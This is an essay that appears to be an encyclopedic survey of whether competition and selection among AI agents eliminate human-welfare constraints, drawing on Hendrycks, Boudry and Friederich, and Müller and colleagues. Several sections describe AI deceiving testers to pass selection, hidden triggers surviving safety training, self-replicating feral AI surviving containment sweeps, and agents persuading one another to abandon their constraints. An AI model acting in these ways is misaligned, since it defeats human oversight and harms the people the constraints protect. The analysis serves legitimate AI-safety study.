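# Whether competition among AI systems selects against agents constrained by human welfare

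## What the question asks and the evolutionary ideas behind it

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing software, buying goods or answering customers. Running them costs money, mostly for computing power, and an agent that earns more than it costs gives its owner a reason to run more copies. Some agents may be disposed to spend resources on people, or to forgo gains that would harm them. This disposition is a human-welfare constraint ("the constraint"). Agents without it may grow faster because they can use those resources for growth. Whether competition would then remove the agents that have the constraint is a question about natural selection, and researchers have borrowed most of their tools for studying it from evolutionary biology.

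### Two agents that differ in one respect

Two hypothetical agents sell the same bookkeeping service, equally well and at the same price. Both run on rented computers, and income from one period pays for the copies that run in the next. The first agent gives 2% of its income to clinics, while the second spends everything on more copies. If each starts with 1,000 copies, and a copy earns enough to pay for 1.2 copies in the next period, then after one period the second agent has 1,200 copies and the first has 1,176. After fifty periods, the first has about 36 copies for every 100 of the second.

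Papers on the subject often call a constrained agent "aligned" or "altruist" and an unconstrained one "self-directed" or "selfish". The two differ only in conduct. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines alignment by what a system does and how this affects its reproduction, regardless of its internal objectives. An agent that gives because its developer wrote a rule therefore counts the same as one that in some sense cares.

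The fitness of a type of agent is how fast it increases its numbers or its share of resources. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the word in much the same way, for the degree to which an AI system propagates. Lo and Zhao measure population in AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power sufficient to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several instances, so population size measures computing power rather than the number of products on sale. Instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes roughly three months to a year.

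The cost of the constraint, written *c*, is the share of growth or income that a constrained agent gives up compared with an otherwise equal rival. For the bookkeeping agents, losing 2% of income means losing 2% of growth, because they must buy all their capacity again each period. An agent that owns durable hardware loses less growth. If its profit would add 20% to its stock each generation and it gives away 2% of that profit, its stock grows by a factor of 1.196 while its rival's grows by 1.2, so its cost in growth is only about 0.33%. The cost of refusals is harder to calculate, since most of the time they don't reduce income. An agent that turns down a deal worth a fifth of its income once in ten generations ends up slightly further behind than one that gives away 2% every generation, because growth compounds and a bad generation lowers the base for all the later ones.

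### Dying out, surviving as a minority, and doing too little

A constrained type whose share is falling may die out or persist as a minority. It may also survive, even as the majority, while doing too little for people. If people needed 5% of the income of an AI economy to live decently, and every surviving agent gave them 0.5%, the constraint would have survived competition without achieving its purpose. For this reason, Lo and Zhao distinguish between whether alignment emerges, whether it persists and whether it is sufficient for human survival.

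A type's share also differs from the amount it can spend. In the example above, the constrained agent's copies increase by 17.6% a period even as its share falls, so the clinics receive more each period as long as the whole market keeps growing at that pace. Once limits on energy, land or chips slow that growth, the type with the lower fitness stops growing first and then contracts.

### Lewontin's three conditions

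The arithmetic so far assumes that AI systems undergo something like natural selection. The usual test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's theory to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differences in fitness). Parents' contribution to future generations correlates with that of their offspring (heredity). While all three hold, the population will evolve.

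Lewontin pointed out that these principles specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would do as well as genes. They also do not require scarcity. Selection occurs between two bacterial strains in a surplus of nutrient broth if one divides faster. The "individual" can be a molecule, an organism, a population or a species. In AI, the principles could hold at three levels at once.

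| Condition | AI models | AI agents | Firms that run them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Model families differ in design, training data and trained dispositions | Copies of one model differ in instructions, tools and limits on their conduct | Firms differ in what they spend on safety and which business they refuse |
| Differences in fitness | Some models attract more users and more computing power | Some agents earn more, and their owners run more copies | Some firms expand while others shrink or close |
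| Heredity | Developers build new versions from earlier weights, data and methods | Operators copy set-ups that worked | Firms keep their policies and imitate successful competitors |

Heredity matters most for the human-welfare constraint, because competition can only remove or preserve a disposition that passes from one version to the next. A developer that trains each new model on a fresh set of rules could restore in one cycle a constraint that competition had weakened over twenty, or drop one that had survived. Lo and Zhao therefore treat how faithfully AI systems inherit traits as a matter of design. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, add that Lewontin's conditions are minimal, and that a process can meet them to varying degrees. When developers borrow improvements from one another, or redesign a system in one large leap, the separate lines of descent that biologists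 usually study become tangled, and natural selection has less influence.

A variant's fitness depends on its environment. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let RNA molecules replicate and mutate. With an inhibitor of RNA synthesis in the mixture, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Whether a constraint puts an agent at a disadvantage likewise depends on its surroundings. For example, a rule against deceiving customers does not disadvantage an agent in a market where deception brings in no money.

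### Replicator dynamics and the speed of decline

The standard way to turn fitness differences into a forecast is the replicator equation:

*dx/dt = x (f − f̄)*

Here *x* is a type's share of the population, *f* is its fitness, and *f̄* is the average fitness of all types, weighted by their shares. A type's share grows when its fitness is above the average and shrinks when it is below.

A type's fitness may depend on who else is present, and Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, describe the patterns that can result with two types. If one type does better whatever the mix, it takes over. If each does better when it is rare, the two coexist. If each does better when it is common, the starting mix decides the winner. Biologists call a population evolutionarily stable when rare mutants cannot invade it. A population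 of only one type is stable in the first pattern if it is the winning type, never stable in the second, and always stable in the third.

A constraint that reduces fitness by a fixed fraction *c* and brings no benefit falls under the first pattern. The ratio of constrained to unconstrained agents is multiplied by 1 − *c* in every generation. If constrained agents begin as 99% of the population, the ratio starts at 99 to 1, and they fall to half the population after *n* generations, where (1 − *c*)ⁿ = 1/99. The table gives the result for the rented and owned computers described above, and for a larger reduction of 10%.

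| Cost per generation | Generations from 99% to half | Years, at three months each | Years, at one year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 1,376 | 344 | 1,376 |
| 2% | 227 | 57 | 227 |
| 10% | 44 | 11 | 44 |

This range matters in practice. With a 10% disadvantage and four generations a year, constrained agents go from nearly all of the population to a minority within about a decade. With a disadvantage of a third of a percent, the same shift takes centuries, during which almost everything else about the market would have changed.

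The decline also begins slowly. With a 2% disadvantage, a constrained type that starts at 99% of the population loses about 0.02 percentage points in the first generation and still holds 93% after a hundred. When it holds about half the population, it loses half a percentage point per generation, and it takes another 227 generations to fall from half to 1%. At four generations a year, someone who watched only the first 25 years might reasonably conclude that little was changing. Starting with fewer rivals adds little time, since a start at 99.9% instead of 99% delays the decline by about 114 generations.

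These figures assume that the competing agents are otherwise equal. Tarnita and Traulsen criticise their field for normally using the replicator equation as if all differences in fitness came from the one interaction under study. When types also differ in how fast they grow on their own, a type that loses in the interaction can survive or even win. For example, a constrained agent that bears a 2% cost would still outgrow its rival if, for unrelated reasons, it got 3% more copies out of each unit of income.

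### People stand outside the AI population

Many organisms help others even when doing so lowers their own chances of surviving or reproducing, and biologists have several explanations for this. Under kin selection, help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry the same disposition to help. Under reciprocity, the recipient helps the giver in turn. In some populations, helpers are grouped together, so they mostly help one another. In each case, some of the benefit goes to individuals that carry the disposition, which keeps it in the population.

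People are not members of the AI population, so a patient at one of the clinics carries no copy of the bookkeeping agent's policy and does not count towards *x*. If the agent had spent the same money on other instances of its own lineage, the lineage would have recovered at least part of the cost. Money spent on people leaves the population, and it raises the agent's fitness only if something returns it to the agent. Darwin likewise argued in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that selection never gives one species a trait that serves only to benefit or harm another. A trait can be highly useful to another species, but it must also be useful to its possessor.

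A constrained agent gains no advantage over its rival from a return that all lineages share. Healthier and richer people may buy more AI services, and this may repay the gift for the AI population as a whole, but lineages that gave nothing benefit too. Suppose that the clinics raise every agent's income by 5%. The constrained agent then grows by a factor of 1.05 × 0.98 each generation and its rival by 1.05, so its size relative to the rival's still shrinks by 2% a generation. To break even, the constrained agent needs extra income that its rival does not get, about 2.04% when the constraint costs 2% and 11.1% when it costs 10%.

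For the same reason, the case is harder than the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game that theorists most often use to study cooperation. In that game, a defector always does better than the cooperator it meets, but a population of cooperators does better than a population of defectors. Constrained AI agents have no such group advantage by default. Unless people give something back, a constrained population grows more slowly than an unconstrained one, just as a single constrained agent grows more slowly than its rival.

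### From Butler to the formal models

The idea that machines would treat people well because machines need people is as old as the evolutionary view of machines. It appears in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the novelist Samuel Butler published as Cellarius in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. Butler held that usefulness to man had done for machines what natural selection had done for plants and animals. He thought machines would in time become the superior race, and man would be to them what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected them to treat people kindly, since they depended on people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. But he thought this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and that people had every interest in helping them do so. Butler still ended the letter by calling for every machine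 to be destroyed immediately.

The bookkeeping example shows a gap in the argument. If machines in general depend on people, they would do worse without them. But it does not follow that a kind machine leaves more descendants than an indifferent one, because both benefit from the same human caretakers.

More than a century later, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin returned to the subject in *Artificial Life* (1990), a Los Alamos preprint of the paper they published in 1991. They predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would emerge within fifty to a hundred years, and thought economic incentives made this unavoidable. At first people would modify the organisms' designs for commercial purposes, which would benefit both people and the organisms. Later the organisms might take control of their own designs and become "self-modifying, autonomous tools", and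 competition with humans could follow. They would also evolve much faster than biological organisms, because improvements would come from deliberate redesign rather than random mutation and would pass directly to the next generation. Farmer and Belin hoped that superior intelligence might bring enlightened behaviour, but gave no mechanism by which selection would favour it.

Hendrycks applied Lewontin's conditions to AI agents in 2023, still largely in prose. Mathematical treatments followed, several of them in 2026. Among those listed in Lo and Zhao's survey, Harris models AI systems that design their own successors, and Chakraborty models humans and AI as two populations whose growth depends on each other. Brennan, Lo and Zhao study how selection and learning shape an agent's choice between performing its task and complying with rules of conduct. Lo and Zhao return to Butler's conjecture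 and find that dependence on people favours beneficial machines only if people direct their help towards those machines in particular.

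## Whether AI development is natural selection or breeding

Lewontin's conditions hold for both wild wolves and dairy cows, but farmers decide which cows breed. Breeders can therefore preserve traits that would soon disappear in the wild, such as a cow's capacity to produce far more milk than her calf can drink. AI developers also decide which models to train, release and withdraw. If they have as much control over selection as farmers do, they could maintain a human-welfare constraint even though it makes their models less competitive, but they could not do so for long if competition dictates their choices.

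### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. He defines selfishness as conduct that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. An AI that helps other AIs but not people therefore counts as selfish, as does an AI that puts people out of work, even if it has no concept of a person.

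Hendrycks argues first that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that each version resemble the one before. Imitation is enough, as is reusing data and training environments, even when a developer trains every model from scratch. Agents differ in fitness because buyers prefer accurate and efficient ones, though buyers may also keep an agent that merely appears useful, or one so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be inconvenient. Because these conditions are easy to meet, Hendrycks regards selection among AI systems as assured and only its strength as uncertain. Its strength depends on how fast the systems change, how much they vary and how hard their makers compete.

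Hendrycks gives the example of a company that tells its agent not to break the law and a less responsible company that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that the first must refuse. It may rarely use these options, but it gains an advantage whenever one succeeds, and companies copy successful designs. Hendrycks expects companies to cut back human checks at the same time, for efficiency.

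The value of the extra options depends on the risk of detection. Suppose an illegal deal adds 20% to an agent's income for one generation, but the agent loses the whole generation's income if the authorities catch it. On average, the deal raises income only if they catch fewer than one offender in six. An agent that judges these odds well will take only the deals with a low enough risk of detection, so the looser rule can only help it. An agent that misjudges the odds may do worse than its law-abiding rival.

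Hendrycks then argues that the biological explanations for altruism all fail between AIs and people.

- **Reciprocity.** This works while people have something to offer, but AIs far more capable than any human would gain little from the exchange. People, he notes, rarely cooperate with ravens.
- **Reputation.** Helpful individuals receive more help from third parties. Hendrycks treats this as a form of reciprocity, with the same limit. AIs might value a good name among other AIs, and people would be left out.
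- **Kinship.** Help for a relative can spread when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost. People carry none of an AI's information, so no benefit to them is large enough. Kinship would incline AIs towards other AIs.
- **Groups.** Groups of cooperators can outgrow groups of cheats. But a mixed group of AIs and people would also have to outgrow the AIs that could break away from it, and it would do so only if the people added something.

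He also considers whether more intelligent AIs would reason their way to better morals. This would protect people only if moral truths exist, can be discovered and favour people, and if AIs act on them. He thinks relying on all of this would be folly. He has more hope for incentives, for artificial consciences and for institutions that restrain selfish agents.

The arguments about reciprocity and reputation apply only to AIs that no longer need people. While AIs still depend on human customers, owners and engineers, people have a lot to offer them. The early objections to the paper focused on this period.

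### Two early objections

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. He asked why anyone would reach so extreme a conclusion from verbal arguments when biology and economics have many suitable models, and he proposed two ingredients for such a model. First, people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and most people do not look for ruthlessness in an assistant. Second, people can use contracts that reward an AI for good results, as employers do with staff whose effort they cannot fully observe. If AIs were indifferent to risk, such contracts might produce the best possible outcome. If AIs disliked risk, they would shirk to some extent, and people would stop investing in any that shirked altogether.

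Both ingredients could offset a constrained agent's disadvantages as long as people still do the choosing, though Cowen limited them to the early stages. But an agent can please its user without protecting people in general, as when a purchasing agent pleases its owner by cheating suppliers.

The other objection was a comment on *AI and Evolution* (2023), a summary that Hendrycks posted as Dan H on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The commenter, EJT, distinguished two meanings of altruism. Behaviour is evolutionarily altruistic if it lowers the helper's fitness and raises the recipient's. It is functionally altruistic if concern for others motivates it. Parents who look after their child out of love are functionally altruistic, but they do not lower their own fitness. A babysitter who works long hours purely for money may be evolutionarily but not functionally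 altruistic, if the job helps a stranger's child to survive and leaves the sitter with fewer children.

EJT argued that Hendrycks moves from one meaning to the other. Selection works against behaviour that lowers fitness. If people prefer to keep and copy AIs that seem to care about them, caring raises fitness, so selection does not work against it. Selfish AIs could pretend to care, but that would take patience, deceptive skill and an understanding of their own situation, and developers might remove them before they had all three.

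EJT argues that the constraint might have no net cost, because people's preference for agents that have it could bring in enough extra income to offset it. In answer to Hendrycks's point about extra options, EJT says that an agent that cares about people need not follow rigid rules and can break one when doing so protects people. That flexibility doesn't help an agent that must refuse certain acts outright, and many of the limits companies would want to write require outright refusal.

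### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to calling AI development "natural" selection. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Bacteria in a dish, a textbook case of natural selection, sit near one corner. Empires that grow without clearly reproducing and computer viruses that copy themselves without mutation are marginal cases. The table compares the textbook case with AI development on the dimensions that matter most to their argument.

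| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of steps | Usually small | Sometimes complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals and from older systems |
| Selection | No one chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

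Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension the most important. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are met both when a predator catches slow rabbits and when a breeder removes them, but the two can produce very different animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. Dog breeders selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and people often killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. Lewontin's conditions held throughout, and the result was the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks uses the broad definition to show that selection will occur, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection.

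When they wrote, people fully controlled which AI systems were developed and marketed. GPT-4, as they put it, did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They expected developers to weed out systems that showed signs of selfishness or deceit.

Domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, and the paper gives the example of an army that breeds them to be lethal. This matters a great deal for the human-welfare constraint, because the paper is about whether AIs will come to seek dominance, and an agent can fail to protect people without seeking dominance. A perfectly docile agent does what its owner wants, so whether it spares anyone else depends on the owner, the law and the criteria by which developers choose the next model.

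They also consider an AI that understands the criteria and hides its selfishness to pass. They agree that such an agent would try to subvert its own domestication, but reply that it would already have to be selfish, so the scenario cannot explain where selfishness comes from. Natural selection would be responsible only if deceit built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They allow that a deceptive AI could still cause a sudden catastrophe, but hold that evolution would not be the cause.

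Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AIs began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would "go feral", and the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts could follow. They add that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. Planning may eliminate a human-welfare constraint faster. If the constraint slows growth by 2%, blind selection takes hundreds of generations to turn a constrained majority into a minority. An AI that designs its successors to grow as fast as possible could identify the constraint and remove it in one generation.

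### Breeders who compete with one another

Hendrycks anticipated the appeal to breeding in an appendix to the 2023 paper. He argues that competitive pressure often leads the people who nominally control AI to select whatever keeps them in business, which may differ from what they would choose freely. He sees little point in calling selection artificial when people select AIs for competitiveness, and on this view nearly all industrial AI development is natural selection. He adds that a careful developer cannot stop others from building more selfish and fitter agents, and that people may be unable to withdraw a system once they depend on it.

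Boudry and Friederich argue that the meaning of "natural selection" shifts in this passage. But the passage also contains a claim about competition that holds whether the process is called natural selection or breeding. Suppose that ten firms of equal size breed AI agents, and that nine of them restore a constraint in every generation and grow 2% less per generation as a result. The constraint never weakens inside those nine firms, but the tenth firm grows faster, and after fifty generations its share of the market has risen from 10% to about 23%. Domestication therefore hasn't prevented selection between firms. If customers or regulators make up the 2%, all ten firms grow at the same rate.

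The dispute is therefore about what the breeders' own survival depends on. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators demanded them, and accidents destroyed reputations. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that rival suppliers would neglect safety.

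An airline's safety record matters to its customers because they are on the plane, but most people a nuclear accident would harm have no say in who builds the reactor and depend on regulators and courts for their safety. Many of the people a constrained AI agent would avoid harming, such as a client's competitors or the residents of a town the client could pollute, also depend on regulators and courts. They don't choose the agent, so consumer preference alone gives them little protection.

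Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than either industry. It has far more uses, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known kinds of failure, and its makers understand its inner workings less well. They reply that wide use will bring many kinds of testing, and that breeders have nearly always worked without understanding the underlying biology. For most of history farmers knew nothing about genes, and some of their potato varieties turned poisonous. Breeding under such conditions is still not blind, though a breeder can select for one trait and get another, as happened with the potatoes.

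### Breeder and ecosystem selection

In April 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They consider systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve, and distinguish two kinds of scenario. Under breeder selection, people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce. Under ecosystem selection, systems spread through their own success in an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral, but they are much less confident that AI will stay on the safe, domesticated side.

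One example of ecosystem selection is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone directing what they become. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, deception and arms races. This shows that software can evolve selfish behaviour that no programmer wrote. But Tierra ran in a closed system, and its programs had no human customers to please.

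Müller and colleagues think that some methods of AI development are "edging closer" to this situation, above all the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each cycle it picks an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests it on programming tasks. Versions that do well join the archive and can become parents. Because the agents are themselves code, an agent that programs better may also be better at improving itself.

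Boudry replies that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeding programme. People chose the two sets of tasks that largely determine which agents reproduce, SWE-bench (bugs to fix) and Polyglot (coding challenges), and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. He is right on the definition that all sides share. But the tasks measure only programming. A version that lost its constraint along the way would still benefit from a higher score, even though nobody had decided that it should lose the constraint.

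### Traits that nobody selects

An experiment later in the year showed how this can happen. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran markets of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions over 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, whose instructions it copied, with changes, from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know about the payments or the bankruptcies, and had no memory of earlier rounds.

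In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. The average agent got 37% right in the first round, losing about 215 units a round. By the last round, accuracy had reached 94% and the average agent made a profit.

In the other market, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents lost one unit for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they wrote. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. No rule penalised accuracy, but writing out the arithmetic takes tokens, so selection for short answers removed the working and most of the correct answers with it. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

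Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, in which the program removed agents at random. Accuracy drifted up to 67%, so the copying process, if anything, tended to produce longer and better answers, and selection in the token market had overcome that tendency.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI markets. The researchers chose two traits they already knew were linked, and buyers who paid for wrong answers would normally leave. But a missing constraint can be much harder for a buyer to notice than a wrong sum. The same process could weaken a constraint that happens to come with higher costs, for example if an agent that considers the effects on other people uses more tokens.

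The market is also hard to classify as either natural selection or breeding. The researchers controlled all the copying and set the prices, as breeders would, but they did not choose individual winners. "Breeder selection" combines control over the criteria with control over the copying, and one can exist without the other.

| System | What decides which variants spread | Who makes the copies |
|---|---|---|
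| Darwin Gödel Machine | Mainly test scores, on tasks that people chose | The researchers' program |
| Simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues | Profit, under prices that people set | The researchers' program |
| Commercial models | Developers' tests and customers' purchases | Developers |
| Open-weight models | The choices of many separate users | Anyone who downloads them |
| Tierra | Success in getting memory and processing time | The programs themselves, in a closed system |
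| Feral AI | Success in getting computers and avoiding removal | The AI systems themselves |

### Many breeders at once

Müller and colleagues argue that Boudry and Friederich presume central control, which does not exist for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These models are easy to copy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all shape what spreads. Müller and colleagues write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection also acts at several stages, and later stages can bring back traits that the first one removed. A developer may select for docility, but an online platform may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and criminals may select for skill in attack.

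Boudry answers that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced the medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without any central programme, and often without meaning to change anything. Because they wanted different things, the breeds diverged. He thinks a variety of selectors makes AIs less likely to all converge on one selfish type. He compares users with bad intentions to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive, and attributes the harm to people pursuing profit rather than to blind evolution.

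This answers the charge that open-weight models are already feral, but people seeking profit can still remove the constraint as thoroughly as natural selection would. The variety of dog breeds is also a doubtful guide to AI agents. Poodles and sheepdogs do different jobs and don't have to compete with each other. Users of AI agents also want different things, but many want lower costs and higher income, and a costly constraint works against both.

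Müller and colleagues also draw different lessons from Boudry and Friederich about the way AI developers borrow from one another. For Boudry and Friederich, borrowing mixes the lines of descent and weakens natural selection. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, compares it to the way bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. An AI could similarly work out what it needs to survive, then find code that provides it. Steels, in a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, called the potential speed "deeply alarming". Borrowing can both make it harder to tell which lineage is winning and let a useful trait spread faster than any lineage could grow. Useful traits would include ways to avoid a burdensome constraint and ways to make keeping it less burdensome.

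### Cognitive ability and deception

Müller and colleagues' main objection to the comparison with animals is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. Farmers selected for fur colour, milk and the size of corn stalks, none of which made a species harder to control. People keep control of their animals largely because people are cleverer, so breeding AI systems for cognitive ability could close the gap in intelligence that control depends on.

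Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that a system can be skilled in one field without being ambitious. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes software and handles money has opportunities to escape control, whether or not it wants anything. Boudry and Friederich had themselves written that developers would have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems would be more powerful.

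Müller and colleagues add that language models can already deceive and can have hidden triggers that survive safety training, so a breeder may not be able to tell which systems are safe. Boudry regards most such behaviour as storytelling, because a model that has learned from human writing will continue a story about a rogue AI when a tester puts it into one. He also argues that deceit currently lowers an AI's fitness, because developers retrain models that display it.

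Retraining works against the deceit that developers detect. A model that misleads its testers passes the test, and developers carry more of its features into the next version. Breeders generally get the traits they can observe, so the value of selecting for a human-welfare constraint depends on how well developers can observe it.

### Resistance to containment

Müller and colleagues also warn that unless an attempt to remove feral AIs eliminates all of them, it favours the variants best able to survive it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

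This can happen quickly. Suppose a million feral copies are running, and a hundred of them have some feature that makes them harder to find. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the resistant ones. After three sweeps, about one ordinary copy and a dozen resistant ones are left. The sweeps have removed more than 99.99% of the population, but if the survivors multiply again, the next sweep will delete only about half of them, because nearly all of them are resistant.

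The same process would select against the constraint. Agents that stop when people tell them to are the easiest to remove, so the first sweeps would remove the most cooperative copies.

Boudry accepts that feral AIs would probably be very hard to eradicate, and he finds it plausible that an accidental or malicious release is inevitable. He doubts that this would end the world, because computer viruses and their opponents have been in an arms race for decades without a truly catastrophic result, and parasites in nature rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects well-behaved AIs to hunt down the feral ones, and sees an existential danger only if one rogue system improved too fast for anyone to respond.

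A reader who commented on his post added that feral animals keep much of what breeders gave them. Feral dogs still wag their tails, and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. Feral AIs would likewise start with whatever constraints their developers had trained into them. How long these lasted would depend on how much they reduced copying and on the length of a generation. If constrained AIs made 2% fewer copies per generation than unconstrained ones, they would fall from 99% of the population to half in 227 generations. At one generation a day, that would take about seven and a half months.

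### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry argued against the paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026. PNAS ran a condensed version in July as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. In the letter, Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but calls the paper's view of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?*

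Müller and colleagues argued that developers of complex systems can test only outward behaviour, which limits their chances of finding rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry conceded the point and repeated that animal breeders had been in the same position until recently. His comparison holds for common faults but is weaker for rare ones, because a dog that bites once in ten years harms one household, while an AI model with a rare fault may be running in millions of copies.

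They wrote that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or training, and that an AI could use this leverage to gain the ability to copy itself with variations. Boudry answered that real deception needs something that stands to benefit. When a moth's markings fool a bird, the genes for those markings become more common. In his view, a deployed language model does not benefit in this way, because its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

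This seems right for a single conversation but is less clear over a product's lifetime. If a model overstates the quality of its work and customers renew their contracts as a result, its developer earns more and has more reason to build the successor from the same weights and data. This connects deceit to future copies, but only loosely, because many human decisions come in between.

The two sides also disagreed about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle, as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, and argued that a possible collapse of society justifies regulation before the evidence is complete. Boudry objected that the principle ignores the harm of forgoing a technology, and blamed it for deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. He nevertheless supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.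 They still disagree about how near the danger is, and *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), another letter published that month, pointed out that nobody had said how to measure that. Rana and Singh proposed that regulators assess the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, with thresholds that would trigger controls.

### Where systems stood in late 2026

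In late 2026, developers still decided which frontier models to build and release, so breeder selection described the main line of AI development. People also made the choices for open-weight models, but no one controlled all the copying.

Some AI systems could already copy themselves without human help. Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which models exploited weaknesses in other computers and copied themselves onto them. They describe this as a possible route to ecosystem selection, but do not claim that evolution produced the ability. For evolution to follow, the copies would have to differ in ways that they pass on, and find enough computing power to keep replicating for many generations while people tried to remove them.

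In 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and the economist Sylvain Chassang considered whether natural selection could describe what happened. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), he writes that the official reports do not suggest that the agents copied themselves. He finds the accounts more consistent with the spread of ideas, or memes in Richard Dawkins's sense. Agents that had departed from their instructions gained resources and had visible successes, which helped them persuade other agents to join them.

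On this reading, a way of thinking about the task varied and spread. One agent could adopt it from another within a single run, without being copied or retrained. Control over reproduction would not prevent this, although it is the biologists' test of domestication and the remedy that Müller and colleagues rank first. Even if a developer controlled every copy made of a model, agents could persuade one another to abandon the constraint after release. Ideas that favour the constraint could spread in the same way, but an agent that gains resources from an idea has more opportunities to pass it on.

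## What competition does to costly moral conduct among people and firms

Competition among AI agents is recent, but firms have long faced rivals who save money by harming others. Economists have studied the effects of this competition in theory, in laboratory markets and in real industries. They find that competition drives out costly moral conduct in some markets and rewards it in others, depending largely on what customers want and what they can see of firms' conduct.

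### Shleifer's argument

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that practices usually blamed on greed often spread because of competition. He assumed that a firm's owner values ethical conduct but gives up some of it when income falls. If a rival cuts its costs by hiring children, it can lower its price, which reduces the market price and the owner's income. The owner then becomes less willing to pay for an adult workforce. In a more competitive market, the owner must hire children or close.

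Suppose every shoe firm sells a pair for 100 and spends 95, including 3 extra to employ only adults. If rivals switch to child labour and pass on the saving, the price falls to 97, and a firm that still employs only adults earns 2 a pair instead of 5. If competition had already cut profits to 2 a pair before the switch, that firm would lose 1 a pair. Shleifer therefore expected protests to work best on firms with profits to spare. Nike earns extra from its name and can afford to give up child labour, but a subcontractor without that extra profit cannot.

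The argument applies to misconduct that cuts costs. An importer who bribes a customs officer to reduce the duty gains an advantage over honest importers, and neither the importer nor the officer has a reason to report the bribe. If an official demands a bribe for a permit that a firm is entitled to, the firm's costs rise and it has a reason to complain. Competition among firms spreads only the first kind of bribery, though the second can spread when officials have to buy their posts and honest candidates cannot afford them.

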